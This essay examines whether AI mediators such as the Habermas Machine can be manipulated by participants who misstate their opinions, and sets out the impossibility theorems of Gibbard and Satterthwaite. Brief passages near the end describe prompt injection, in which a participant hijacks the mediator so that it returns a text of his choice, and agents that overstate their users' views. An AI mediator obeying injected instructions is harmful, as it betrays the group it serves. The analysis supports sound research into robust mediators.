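# Strategy-proofness and manipulation in AI-mediated group decisions

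## How an AI mediator turns opinions into a group statement

An AI mediator takes in what the members of a group write about a disputed question and returns one text, the group statement, as the group's position. Its job, like a human facilitator's, is to draft something most of them could sign. Suppose five people use one to work out a common position on compulsory voting. One of them mildly favours it, suspects that the other four do not, and wants the group statement to lean his way. He can write what he thinks, or he can claim to favour it without reservation, hoping that a mediator built to find common ground will then produce a statement closer to his real view. A procedure is strategy-proof if no participant can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their opinion, whatever the others submit. Whether an AI mediator has this property depends on how it turns the participants'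 opinions into a statement.

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, presented the Habermas Machine in *Science* in October 2024, and most of the later literature uses it as the starting example. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the political theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most prominent AI tool for finding common ground. It combines two language models with a voting rule, which it applies twice, to two different kinds of ballot.

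### From written opinions to four drafts

A session begins with a yes-or-no question. Each participant marks how much they agree with one answer to it and writes an opinion of three to ten sentences, according to *Habermas Machine*, a LessWrong explainer of the study. A generative model then uses these opinions to write candidate group statements. The model has 70 billion parameters and, according to the explainer, writes 16 candidates independently of one another. This number can be changed, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), an essay that revisits the system, gives 32 as an example.

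The candidates differ because the model samples its words at random. The designers stopped it from proposing exactly the same text twice, but added nothing to make the candidates cover the range of views in the group. A candidate can also contain ideas that no participant supplied. In a published session on compulsory voting, the winning draft mainly opposed compulsion and proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, an idea that appeared in none of the opinions. So a participant cannot steer the drafts simply by working out an average of five positions and writing whatever would shift it.

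Next comes the personalized reward model, a much smaller language model of 1.4 billion parameters that estimates how one particular person would receive one particular draft. Its input is the question, that person's opinion and a single candidate statement, and its output is a number. The researchers trained it on rankings by real participants, which they broke down into pairs and fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into choice probabilities. If r(s) and r(t) are the scores of statements s and t for a given participant, the probability that he prefers s to t is

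exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + exp(r(t))).

A one-point lead in score thus corresponds to a probability of about 73 per cent. The mediator repeats the calculation for each participant and each draft, then sorts each participant's scores from highest to lowest. This gives a predicted ranking, which is the model's estimate, based on the participant's paragraph, of how they would order the drafts.

The sorting step discards the size of the gaps between scores. A predecessor of the Habermas Machine instead combined strengths of preference directly, using formulas that ranged from weighing everyone equally to counting only the most dissenting participant. Tessler and colleagues point out that such a scheme may favour people who dramatically overstate how much they like or dislike an option. With rankings, an exaggerated opinion has an effect only if it changes the order of the drafts or changes which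 drafts the generative model writes.

The mediator then holds a simulated election among the 16 candidates. It treats the predicted rankings as ballots and counts them by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates pair by pair and resolves cycles by the strength of chains of majorities. The mediator runs the whole process four times, and the four winners are the first drafts that participants see. In total, the generative model writes 64 candidates, and the simulated elections eliminate 60 of them without any participant voting.

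### The vote among the members

The participants now rank the four surviving drafts themselves, and the Schulze method picks the winner from these rankings. Chooi and colleagues describe the same two levels of voting and object that the rule is majoritarian at both, because it readily overrides a minority in favor of even a slight majority. In a group of five, if three rankings put a draft first, it wins regardless of the other two. The lone supporter of compulsory voting is therefore unlikely to change the result with his ballot unless the other four are split. He may have more to gain earlier, when his opinion helps determine what the drafts contain.

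The winning draft then goes back to the group for critique. Participants write what they approve of, what they reject and how they would improve the text. The generative model receives these critiques together with the original opinions and the first winner, and writes revised candidates, which go through the same kind of selection. The participants rank the revised drafts, the Schulze method again determines a winner, and the participants choose between the first winner and the revised one. A full round on one question took about 15 minutes. The procedure could repeat the critique and revision, but the study stopped after one revision.

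The group votes on drafts written by an AI, but the process also includes a simulated election. In the members' own vote, a participant fills in a ballot and can choose to rank a strong rival to his preferred draft last. In the simulated election, the reward model derives his ballot from his written opinion, and he never sees that ballot. The mediator uses the opinion both to write the drafts and to predict how he would vote on them. A participant who slants his opinion to influence the drafts therefore also changes his simulated ballot, and he may not be able to tell in which direction.

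The explainer *Habermas Machine* reports that the Schulze method was chosen for its treatment of duplicate candidates and its robustness to strategic voting. Robustness to strategic voting is a better reason for using the method in the members' vote than in the simulated one, because it concerns what a voter can achieve by rearranging his ballot while the list of candidates stays fixed. In the simulated election, a participant cannot rearrange his ballot directly, and giving a different opinion would also change the drafts being ranked.

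### Where a participant submits something

Over one session a participant submits something seven times.

| Stage | What he submits | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | A rating of how far he agrees with an answer to the question | The researchers compare it with his later rating |
| Opening | A written opinion | The generative model drafts from it, and the reward model predicts his ranking from it |
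| First vote | A ranking of the four drafts | The Schulze method picks the first winner |
| Critique round | A written critique of the winner | The generative model revises the text in the light of it |
| Second vote | A ranking of the revised drafts | The Schulze method picks the revised winner |
| Final choice | A preference between the first and the revised winner | It helps settle which text stands as the group statement |
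| Close | A second rating, and an account of whether his view changed | The researchers use it to measure convergence |

The two ratings are collected for the study and do not affect the group statement. The other five submissions can all change it. Two are rankings of a short fixed list and one is a choice between two texts, which are the kinds of input voting theory was designed for. The opinion and the critique are free prose, with no list of permitted answers.

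Participants in earlier sessions also helped shape the mediator that later groups used, because the researchers trained both models on their submissions. The reward model learned from their rankings what people with a given opinion tend to prefer. Participants also rated the quality of statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers trained the generative model on statements that averaged above five, in three successive iterations of roughly 5,000 samples each.

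Future versions may give participants more ways to manipulate the result. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct mistakes, and having the system ask clarifying questions when it is unsure of someone's preferences. Both proposals address a real weakness, since the reward model may mispredict the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. But they would also let a strategic participant see and change the predicted ranking that serves as his ballot, which he can't do now. Tessler and colleagues present corrections as improving accuracy, which they do if the participant is sincere.

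### What the study found

*Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that the experiments involved 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. They discussed subjects such as immigration, climate change and universal childcare in groups of up to five. Participants preferred the machine's statement to one written by a human mediator in 56 per cent of cases. That lead is modest, and the human mediators were untrained people from the same pool as the participants, so the result does not show that the machine outperforms professional facilitators. Disagreement within groups fell after mediated discussions but not after unmediated ones. The researchers found consistent results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the country's demographics.

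After the first stage, the statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the size of each group. After the critique round, they tended to give the minority more than proportional weight.

The most important result for manipulation comes from ablation experiments, in which the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. They compared the full system with versions that lacked the simulated election (the reward model and the aggregation of its predictions), the generator's fine-tuning, or both. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election did most to produce statements that groups endorsed highly. If that holds in general, removing the predicted ballots to guard against misreported opinions would also remove much of the statements' quality.

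The election may not help in every mediator built on the same plan. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested the Habermas procedure as a baseline, using the openly available model Gemma 2 9B to write the statements and varying the number of candidates from one to 50. With one candidate there is nothing to elect, so if the election helps, scores should improve as candidates are added. The paper found no clear improvement on its automatic measure, where lower is better: the procedure scored 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with 50 when Gemma did the scoring, and 12.20 and 12.82 when Llama did. No human participants judged these statements, so the result does not contradict the ablations, which rest on what people endorsed. It does suggest that the election's benefit depends on how well the predicted rankings match people's own.

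### Old and new models

Both parts of the Habermas Machine are fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, a language model that was already dated when the study appeared. The researchers compared their reward model with a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave Gemini a person's opinion and had it rank the candidate statements, once using the probability it assigned to each text and once by asking it for a ranking. Gemini did better than chance but clearly worse than the small Chinchilla model, whose advantage came from training on thousands of human rankings for this task. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old too, so the comparison doesn't show how well a current model would predict rankings without special training.

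Most later mediators don't use Chinchilla. Tessler and colleagues note that the same procedure can be built from prompted chatbots such as Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude. The experiments with Gemma used a model that anyone can download. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which users' own AI agents write and rank the candidate statements before the Schulze method picks a winner. A result about manipulation from the original system may therefore not hold for later ones, because even if the voting rule is the same, the drafts and predicted rankings come from models that can respond quite differently to the same exaggerated paragraph.

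### The assumption of sincerity

Tessler and colleagues took participants at their word, and they acknowledge that the system "assumes that individuals sincerely input their preferences". They add that if participants misrepresent their opinions, the group statement may not reflect the true common ground. The published results cannot show how often that happened, because success was also measured by what participants reported. A participant who overstated his view at the start and then endorsed a statement that had moved towards him would look in the data like someone who had found common ground.

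Such behaviour may well have been rare. Participants had little evident stake in the wording of a statement about childcare or the voting age. They also did not interact directly with each other, an arrangement known as caucus mediation, which makes it hard to guess what others have written and work out a useful lie. But it also means that nobody in the group can challenge an insincere opinion. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would take part in good faith if real political stakes were involved.

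Misreporting may not always be harmful. The essay observes that strategic voting can sometimes encourage coalitions and consensus, but that its effects are hard to predict in a system this complex. The complexity gives limited protection against manipulation, since some participants might learn how to manipulate the result through repeated use, without understanding how the mediator works. The essay calls for research and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) to establish what rational strategic behaviour would look like in AI-mediated deliberation and how likely people are to engage in it. It also asks for ways to detect insincere input and encourage truthful participation, and raises the possibility of an aggregation rule designed to account for strategic behaviour from the outset.

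## What strategy-proofness means when people report in writing

Voting theorists define strategy-proofness for procedures in which people report something with one obvious honest version, such as a ranking. Take a single participant. Write h for his honest report, a for any other report he could submit instead, o for the reports of everyone else, and M for the procedure that turns reports into a group statement. The procedure is strategy-proof if

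M(h, o) ≥ M(a, o)

for every participant, every true preference, every o and every a, where ≥ means "at least as good as, by this participant's true preference".

Each "every" makes the condition harder to meet. A procedure fails if honesty is the best choice for four members of a group but not for the fifth, or for everyone except people with unusual preferences, such as wanting the vaguest statement on offer. Honesty must be the best reply to any reports from the others, including dishonest ones, so a participant never needs to guess what they have written. When the report is a written opinion, the alternatives to honesty include any text the participant could submit.

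A procedure is not strategy-proof if there is even one case in which someone would get a result they prefer by lying about their preference, given some set of reports from the others. That person need not know that the lie would work, and nobody need ever tell it. Finding one such case in a test therefore proves that the procedure is not strategy-proof, but such a case may still exist if the test finds none.

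Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Three people rate a chatbot's response from 0 to 10, and the procedure takes the average. One of them thinks the response deserves a 3 and suspects that the other two will give it a 6. If he reports 3, the average is 5. If he reports 0, it is 4, closer to the 3 he considers right. If the procedure takes the median instead, the result is 6 either way. No other lie would help him, because a person below the median can only move it by reporting a number above it, which pushes it further away.

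A language model samples its drafts at random, so the same reports can produce different statements on different runs, and M(h, o) is a lottery over statements. Strategy-proofness can then require honesty to be best on every draw of the random numbers, or only on average. The second requirement is easier to meet, but it depends on how much better one statement is than another, and a ranking shows only their order.

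### Weaker standards, and a stronger one

Gibbard's theorem rules out full strategy-proofness for most voting rules that anyone would want to use, so researchers also work with weaker standards.

Honesty is an equilibrium if nobody gains by lying when everyone else is honest. Strategy-proofness requires that nobody gains by lying whatever the others submit. For rankings, the two standards are equivalent if they must hold for all possible true preferences, because any ranking the others submit could be somebody's honest one. For text, strategy-proofness is stronger, because people can submit texts that no honest person would write, such as a paragraph of orders to the model. Honesty could be an equilibrium under a mediator even if someone could gain by lying when another person submits such a text.

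A still weaker standard requires only that honesty be best on average, given what a participant believes about the others. In the ratings example, the man whose true rating is 3 has no reason to lie under averaging if he is sure that the others will also say 3, but he has a good reason if he expects each of them to say 6. Whether a rule meets this standard therefore depends on beliefs that the designer does not control. Conitzer and colleagues accept that people may have less incentive to manipulate when they know little about the others' preferences or the voting rule. But they warn that designers often cannot guarantee such ignorance, just as they cannot guarantee computer security through obscurity.

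Another approach allows lies that benefit the liar, as long as the benefit is small. With three raters, one person can never shift the average by more than 3.3 points. With 100 raters, the limit is a tenth of a point, so by this standard averaging is nearly strategy-proof in a large group. Nothing guarantees a similar limit for written opinions. One striking paragraph among a hundred may move the group statement by much more than a hundredth.

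A procedure can also permit profitable lies that people would be unlikely to notice. A profitable lie counts as obvious if its best possible result is better than the best possible result of being honest, or if its worst possible result is better than the worst possible result of being honest. Saying 0 instead of 3 is an obvious lie. In the worst case, both of the others say 10, and the average ends up 3.7 points from the liar's ideal, compared with 4.7 if he had been honest. He can work this out without knowing anything about the others. With an AI mediator, a participant can hardly imagine the best and worst results that other people's paragraphs might lead to, so fewer lies are likely to be obvious, at least to a newcomer.

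Strategy-proofness only rules out gains from one person lying alone. A procedure is group strategy-proof if no set of participants can all benefit by misreporting together. A stricter version also rules out joint misreports that benefit one member without harming the others. For example, three people in a group of five might change the outcome by agreeing to leave the same concession out of their written opinions, even if one person's omission would have changed nothing.

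### One view, many honest texts

A participant who prefers draft B to draft A and draft A to draft C has exactly one honest ranking to submit, but he can write his opinion on compulsory voting honestly in many ways. He can open with turnout or with his worry about coercion, and he can write three sentences or ten. So for text, h stands for a set of honest reports, and the definition of strategy-proofness can mean several things.

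The strictest reading of strategy-proofness requires every honest text to serve the participant at least as well as any other text. Any two honest texts must then do equally well, so a mediator fails if reordering the sentences of an honest report changes the result. The most lenient reading requires only that some honest text do at least as well as every alternative. Participants then never need to lie, but they may have to search for the honest wording that works best, and a fluent writer will find it sooner.

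An intermediate reading compares honest texts only with dishonest ones and requires every honest text to do at least as well as every dishonest one. This is the closest to the ordinary question of whether people can gain by lying. It is still demanding, because a clumsy honest paragraph has to do as well as a clever false one.

The difficulty remains when software converts the text into something more formal, because two honest paragraphs by the same person can lead the software to different rankings. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people comment in their own words and having a language model interpret the comments as preference data, such as a partial ranking or a set of ratings. The personalized reward model in the Habermas Machine does a similar job.

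### What makes a text honest

One criterion is true content, which requires the writer to believe every claim in the text, including those about himself. A second is full content, meaning that a fair reader would correctly understand his position and how strongly he holds it. Full content cannot require him to write down everything he thinks, since the Habermas Machine asks for three to ten sentences. A third criterion compares the text with what he would have written if he had known it could not affect the result. The table applies all three to some hard cases.

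| Case | True content | Full content | Same text if it had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true opinion, stated more forcefully than felt | Passes, unless he claims a strength of feeling he lacks | Fails | Fails, unless he always writes that way |
| A concession left out | Passes | Fails if it would change a reader's idea of his position | Depends on why he left it out |
| A text polished by a chatbot | Passes if he believes every sentence | Passes if his qualifications survive | Passes if he wanted help with expression only |
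| A moderate who poses as undecided | Fails if he says he is undecided | Fails | Fails |
| A persuasive argument the writer does not believe | Fails | Passes as to his position, fails as to his reasons | Probably fails |

True content is the easiest of the three to apply and permits the most manipulation. The mild supporter of compulsory voting can write five sentences in its favour, believe all of them, and leave out that he would happily accept a publicity campaign instead. Because the reward model has only his paragraph as evidence of his views, it may predict that he would rank a compromise draft near the bottom. The moderate can do much the same without saying anything false about himself, by setting out the arguments on both sides and withholding his own verdict.

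The full-content criterion catches both of these, but it doesn't distinguish calculated omissions from careless ones. The third criterion does, because it depends on the reason for the omission. But nobody can observe what a person would have written under other conditions. People also put less effort into writing that has no effect, so the comparison text might be worse in every respect and no more honest.

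Chatbots make the cases harder to judge. Tessler and colleagues propose an AI coach that would help participants clarify and express their views, partly to offset the advantage of people who write well, but they add that one-on-one coaching carries its own risk of manipulation. Asking a chatbot to make a paragraph clearer is different from asking for the paragraph most likely to move the group statement one's way, even if every sentence in both is true. Low and colleagues point out that reading, writing and returning to a discussion take attention, and the agents on Habermolt spare their users that effort. If an agent overstates its user's view, the report is inaccurate even though the user may not have lied.

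Arguments that the writer doesn't believe pose another problem. Suppose the mild supporter writes that compulsory voting would reduce extremism, which he doubts, because he thinks others will find it convincing. A reader would understand his position but be misled about his reasons for it. A definition concerned only with preferences among statements would not count his paragraph as a misreport, even though it misleads a group that wants a statement backed by its members' reasons.

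The criteria work best together. A text is a misreport if it is untrue or incomplete and the writer would have written it differently if the wording had no effect on the result. Honest confusion and a naturally forceful style then don't count as misreporting.

### Persuasion, model errors and attacks

Persuasion changes what other people want. If the supporter's point about turnout appears in a draft and convinces two opponents, they will sincerely rank the drafts differently. This is compatible with strategy-proofness. But if the mediator has a critique round, the definition must account for persuasion, because the others' critiques depend on a draft that his opinion helped to shape. The definition then has to hold fixed how each of them would respond to any given draft, rather than the words they submit. If a false argument wins over more people than his honest paragraph would have, he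 has gained by misreporting.

The reward model may misread a sincere participant. To limit the effect of such errors, Tessler and colleagues suggest that the system could weigh a range of possible preferences instead of settling on one best guess, and could use voting rules that a few inaccurate ballots do not easily sway. But suppose someone writes an ironic paragraph supporting compulsory voting, and the model predicts that he opposes it. A blunt paragraph that overstates his support could give him a predicted ranking closer to his true one. He would then have gained from a misreport, and the group statement would probably represent the group better. People are therefore likely to gain from some lies when a mediator often misreads them, whatever voting rule it uses.

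Whether a prompt injection counts against strategy-proofness depends on which reports the definition covers. In a prompt injection, a participant submits text that acts on the model as an instruction and expresses no view, true or false. If the definition covers every possible text, a successful injection shows that the mediator is not strategy-proof. A designer may instead claim strategy-proofness only for texts that express an opinion, and treat the rest as a security problem. Both usages are reasonable, but a mediator that meets the narrower definition could still be easy to hijack.

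### What participants want

The definition measures results by the participant's true preference among statements, and people can prefer a statement for different reasons. He may agree most with one draft, which is what the reward model is meant to predict, but want another to become the group statement, perhaps because a blunter text would put more pressure on a government. If the instructions ask him to rank by agreement and he ranks by the effect he hopes for, he misreports his agreement but accurately reports which result he wants. Tessler and colleagues describe common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it deeply, so he could also rank the drafts by what he would accept in that sense.

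Some participants mainly want their view on record, so they care about the text they submit as well as the statement that comes back. This can favour honesty, because someone who dislikes lying will be honest whenever the gain from a lie is smaller than his dislike of telling it. For him, a procedure that offers only small gains from lying may be good enough. It can also work against honesty, if he wants his allies to see him take a hard line. The median in the ratings example is strategy-proof only for people whose sole aim is to bring the result closer to their own rating, so someone who enjoys giving a zero will still give one. The Habermas Machine weakens the motive to impress allies, since nobody needs to know who held which view.

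Others care most about a fair process and will accept a statement they dislike if they think the group reached it properly. Such a person may not want to lie, but may start to if she suspects that everyone else is lying. Strategy-proofness helps her indirectly by removing other people's reason to lie, though it does not protect her from the effects of any lies they still tell. In surveys after the Habermas Machine sessions, participants mostly said that they had had an impact on the outcome and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. These answers suggest that participants were satisfied with the process, but we cannot tell from them which of these aims people had when they wrote.

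### Communicative and strategic action

Habermas's own distinction between communicative and strategic action is close to the one between honest reports and misreports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he held that a speaker claims with every utterance that it is true, that it is right by the relevant norms, and that he is sincere. A listener can reject the utterance on any of these grounds. In communicative action, people coordinate by reaching an understanding based on these claims, while in strategic action they try to influence others to achieve their own ends. Strategic action can also be concealed, when a speaker talks in the normal way and lets his listeners wrongly believe that he is aiming at understanding. A slanted opinion is an example, since it works only if the mediator treats it as sincere.

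The two distinctions do not coincide. In Habermas's later work, as interpreted in Palomo Hernández, *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), people act strategically if they are not open to agreement and only want to impose a position. A participant who states his view exactly and ranks every draft truthfully, but does not intend to listen to anyone, would be acting strategically in this sense, even though he would be a model user of a strategy-proof procedure. Strategic behaviour also does not have to be selfish. Habermas tended to assume that it was, but many critics have rejected this assumption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The formal definition does not require selfishness, so a participant who lies to keep the group from endorsing something he thinks cruel still counts as a manipulator.

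Critics of the Habermas Machine question the idea that people bring finished preferences to the process. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine treats the formation of preferences as external to deliberation and merely maximises their satisfaction. On his account, deliberation should let people consider what their preferences ought to be, through public argument with one another. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, likewise describes a tradition in which collective decisions get their legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind them, and in which people should deliberate for the common good and not for strategic advantage. Volpe objects to the goal of consensus itself. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises his argument, Habermas treated consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discourse and did not think deliberation should be organised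 to produce it.

Part of the charge about maximising satisfaction fits the machine's predecessor better, because the later system counts rankings rather than adding up scores. People's views also changed during the experiments, and participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints. But the objection does apply to the definition of strategy-proofness, which measures gains against a true preference. If someone exaggerates at the start and then changes his mind after reading the first draft, it is unclear which preference to use when judging if he gained from the lie. Conitzer and colleagues also ask whether people's "true" values correspond to anything real, and whether correcting errors in what people report might discard valuable information. One can apply the definition separately at each stage, using the person's preferences at that moment, but this leaves out gains that depend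 on how his views develop.

The reply to the critics is that a mediator used for real decisions will have strategic users, even if strategic behavior conflicts with deliberative ideals. The software receives only text and cannot detect the writer's attitude. If exaggerating helps people get the outcome they want, those who are open to argument lose influence to those who are not, which is bad by the critics' own standards. One can therefore want both a process in which people form their views together and a procedure that gives them no reason to misstate those views afterwards.

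The two aims can still conflict. Public argument would let members challenge an insincere claim, which the machine's private format prevents. But it would also show members what the others think, and in the ratings example, a guess about the others' ratings made the lie worth telling.

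## What the impossibility theorems prove, and whether they cover an AI mediator

In the ratings example, replacing the average with the median took away every reason to lie. No comparable remedy exists for group decisions in general. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured as much in 1961, and Allan Gibbard, a philosopher, and Mark Satterthwaite, an economist, proved it independently in 1973 and 1975. Their theorem concerns procedures that take rankings, leave nothing to chance and select a single alternative. As Gibbard (1977) restates it in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, at least one of the following is true of every such procedure:

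- Somebody can manipulate it.
- It has a dictator, meaning a person who is certain to get his favourite among the possible results.
- It can produce no more than two different results.

The theorem also assumes that people may hold any preferences, a premise that the handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* includes in its statement of the theorem. A dictator here means any voter whose top-ranked option on the ballot always wins. He need not hold any office or even know of his power.

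### Why strategy-proofness leads to a dictator

The proof uses a property called strong monotonicity. Suppose draft A wins and some people then change their ballots, but nobody moves A below a draft they had ranked lower. Under a strongly monotonic rule, A still wins.

*Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2023) derives this property from strategy-proofness by showing that if the property fails, somebody can gain by lying. Suppose A loses after changes of this kind. If people switch to their new ballots one at a time, there must be a first person whose switch replaces A with another draft, say B. If she ranks A above B on her new ballot, then someone whose true preferences match that ballot would do better by submitting the old one. If she ranks B above A on her new ballot, she also did so on the old one, because A has not dropped below anything. Someone whose true preferences match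 the old ballot would then do better by submitting the new one.

The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem is the remaining step, from monotonicity to a dictator. In its smallest case, two people, Ann and Ben, rank three drafts, each of which can win. Monotonicity guarantees that a draft wins if both rank it first, because it wins on some pair of ballots and moving it to the top of both cannot make it lose. A draft also loses if both prefer some other draft to it. If C won although both preferred A, they could move A to the top of their ballots, and C would still rank above every draft it had ranked above before. C would then still win by monotonicity, but A must win because both now rank it first.

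Now suppose Ann ranks the drafts A, B, C and Ben ranks them B, A, C. Draft C loses because both prefer A. Suppose A wins. Ben then moves A to the bottom, making his ballot B, C, A. Draft C still loses because both prefer B. Draft B cannot win either, because it would then still win after Ben moved A back to second place, and A wins on those ballots. So A wins even when Ben ranks it last. He can do nothing more to hurt it, so A wins whenever Ann ranks it first.

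If B had won at the start, the same reasoning would have shown that Ben can impose B. So for any two drafts, either Ann can impose one or Ben can impose the other. In particular, either Ann can impose B or Ben can impose C. Ben cannot impose C, because A wins whenever Ann ranks A first, so Ann can impose B. The same argument with B and C exchanged shows that she can also impose C, which makes her a dictator.

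The last step does not work with only two drafts. For example, if A wins unless both people want B, either person can impose A, but neither is a dictator. Longer versions of the argument cover any number of people and three or more drafts.

### Gibbard's theorem for any kind of message

Gibbard's 1973 paper also contains a more general theorem, which covers written opinions and critiques and from which the theorem about voting follows. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, a lecture on that paper, sets out the definitions. A game form is any procedure without chance in which the result depends on what each person does:

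g : S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ → X

Here X is the set of possible results and Sᵢ is the set of things person i could do, which Gibbard calls strategies. Strategies can be rankings, ratings or paragraphs. A strategy is dominant for someone if it serves their preferences at least as well as any other, whatever everyone else does. A game form is straightforward if every person has a dominant strategy for every preference they might hold. A dictator has, for each possible result, a strategy that brings it about whatever everyone else does. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible results has a dictator.

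The proof reduces the general case to a vote. If a mediator is straightforward, we can pick a dominant text for each person and each preference he might hold. A clerk could then ask people for their rankings and submit the matching texts for them. Together, the clerk and the mediator form an ordinary voting rule. Nobody can gain by giving the clerk a false ranking, because the clerk already submits the dominant text for the true one. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, and if it can produce three or more results, it has a dictator. Gibbard proved that the dictator exists by constructing a collective ranking and applying Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, whereas the argument about Ann and Ben used monotonicity.

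A game form doesn't specify which strategies are honest. To judge whether somebody is lying, one has to add a rule that assigns an honest strategy to each preference, and that rule is hard to state for written opinions. The theorem applies whichever rule one adds, because even the most lenient reading of strategy-proofness is stricter than straightforwardness. It requires that some honest text do at least as well as every alternative, while straightforwardness allows that text to be dishonest. If a mediator has three possible results and no dictator, then for some participant with some preference, the best thing to write depends on what the others write.

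### The premises, applied to a mediator

The Habermas Machine can return a vast number of different statements, so it meets the condition of at least three possible results. The condition applies to the whole session, not just the final majority vote between two texts. Nobody has a reason to lie in that vote because it has only two options, but participants' earlier submissions determine which two texts are in it. The theorem would not cover a mediator whose only possible results were two prepared statements, such as one for compulsory voting and one against, because the session would then amount to a yes-or-no vote.

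Designers intend a mediator to have no dictator, and under the Habermas Machine's voting rule nobody can impose a draft on four others who agree on a different one. A participant could still become a dictator in Gibbard's sense by finding a prompt injection that always made the model return a text of his choice. This would not make the mediator strategy-proof, because Gibbard's theorem shows only that a straightforward game form with three or more results has a dictator, not that every game form with a dictator is straightforward. If the participant with the injection submits an ordinary paragraph instead, the other four still have the same reasons to slant their opinions.

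The 1973 theorem also assumes that the same reports always lead to the same result. A mediator built on a language model breaks this assumption if it samples its output at random. The theorem still applies if the designer removes the randomness, or if honesty has to be the best choice on every draw of the random numbers, because the mediator is an ordinary game form once the draw is fixed. If honesty only has to be best on average, the theorem does not apply, but Gibbard proved separate theorems about lotteries for that case.

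The most doubtful premise is that participants might hold any preferences at all. Suppose that every statement on compulsory voting could be placed on a line from firm opposition to firm support, and that each participant liked a statement less the further it was from their favourite in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Nobody could then rank both ends above the middle, so the theorem would not apply, and the median rule, which chooses the median of the participants' favourites, would be strategy-proof without a dictator.

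But statements usually differ in more than one respect. The winning draft on compulsory voting, for example, opposed compulsion and supported spending on turnout. Border and Jordan studied choices with several dimensions, where people's satisfaction falls quadratically with distance from their ideal point. If everyone judges each dimension separately, taking the median on each is still strategy-proof. But some people may accept less compulsion only if the spending is generous. If preferences can include even a slight dependence of this kind, every strategy-proof rule that adopts a unanimous favourite has a dictator again.

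A milder assumption, which seems natural for drafts that differ by a few words, is that people like two statements almost equally if the statements are almost the same. Barberà and Peleg proved that even under this assumption, every strategy-proof rule with three or more possible results is dictatorial.

### Limits on what people can submit

A designer can control the input to a mediator even without control over the participants' preferences. The mediator could accept only ticked boxes, cut every opinion to three sentences, paraphrase opinions to remove the rhetoric, or convert them into predicted rankings. Gibbard's theorem still applies to all of these designs, because it places no condition on the strategies people have or on how the procedure turns them into a result. The personalized reward model and the simulated election are both part of that procedure. So are the AI agents on a platform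 like Habermolt, where the user's strategy is whatever he tells his agent.

The exception for single-peaked preferences requires people's actual preferences to be single-peaked. It is not enough for the form to accept only single-peaked answers. Suppose the mediator asks three people how much compulsion they favour, from 0 for none to 10 for heavy fines, and returns the median. One of them thinks a half-enforced law is the worst outcome, so he likes 0 best and, among the other numbers, prefers those nearer to either end. The other two report 4 and 8. If he reports 0, the result is 4. If he reports 10, the result is 8, which he prefers, so he has a reason to lie even though the form cannot record his actual preference.

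A reward model that could predict only single-peaked rankings would fail in the same way. Its ballots would appear to meet the condition even when some participants' preferences did not, and those participants would have a motive to misstate their opinions that nobody could detect from the ballots. A designer who wants to rely on the exception needs evidence about the participants themselves.

### What randomness allows

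In his 1977 paper, Gibbard considers procedures that use ranked ballots to assign each alternative a probability and then draw the winner at random using those probabilities. Voters compare the resulting lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of how much they value each alternative, weighted by its probability. A procedure is strategy-proof if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting their ranking, whatever utilities underlie their true ranking.

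Two kinds of procedure play a special part. A unilateral procedure takes account of one voter's ballot and ignores all the others. A duple procedure confines the result to a fixed pair of alternatives. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof procedure is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple ones. In symbols, if d(x, P) is the probability that alternative x wins when the ballots are P, then

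d(x, P) = a₁d₁(x, P) + … + aₘdₘ(x, P),

where each dₜ is unilateral or duple and the weights a₁ to aₘ are positive and add up to one. His examples make this concrete. One procedure draws a ballot from a hat and adopts the alternative at the top of it. Another draws two alternatives from a hat and holds a majority vote between them. A third tosses a coin to decide which of these to use. All are strategy-proof, and Gibbard himself calls them unattractive.

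A further, modest requirement is that an alternative must have no chance of winning when everyone prefers the same other alternative to it. With at least three alternatives, the only strategy-proof procedures that meet this requirement are mixtures of dictatorships. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) states a related consequence, that random dictatorship is the only strategy-proof procedure that treats all voters alike and always adopts a unanimous favourite. Random dictatorship picks a voter, each with equal probability, and adopts that voter's favourite, so the result depends on chance whenever two voters have different favourites.

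These results concern rankings. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the mixture theorem to strategies of any kind, as long as each person has finitely many strategies and there are finitely many possible outcomes. Opinions and statements of limited length meet these conditions, since there are only finitely many of each.

Under the 1978 theorem, a straightforward mediator would have to act as a lottery over two kinds of session. In some it would use only one participant's text, and in others it would let the reports decide between two statements fixed before it read any of them. The Habermas Machine does neither, since it uses everyone's reports together. A draft that three out of five members put first is certain to win their vote, whereas a lottery over single participants would give the other two a substantial chance of getting their way.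 Sampling therefore makes the result of a lie harder to foresee, but it does not make honesty every participant's best choice on average.

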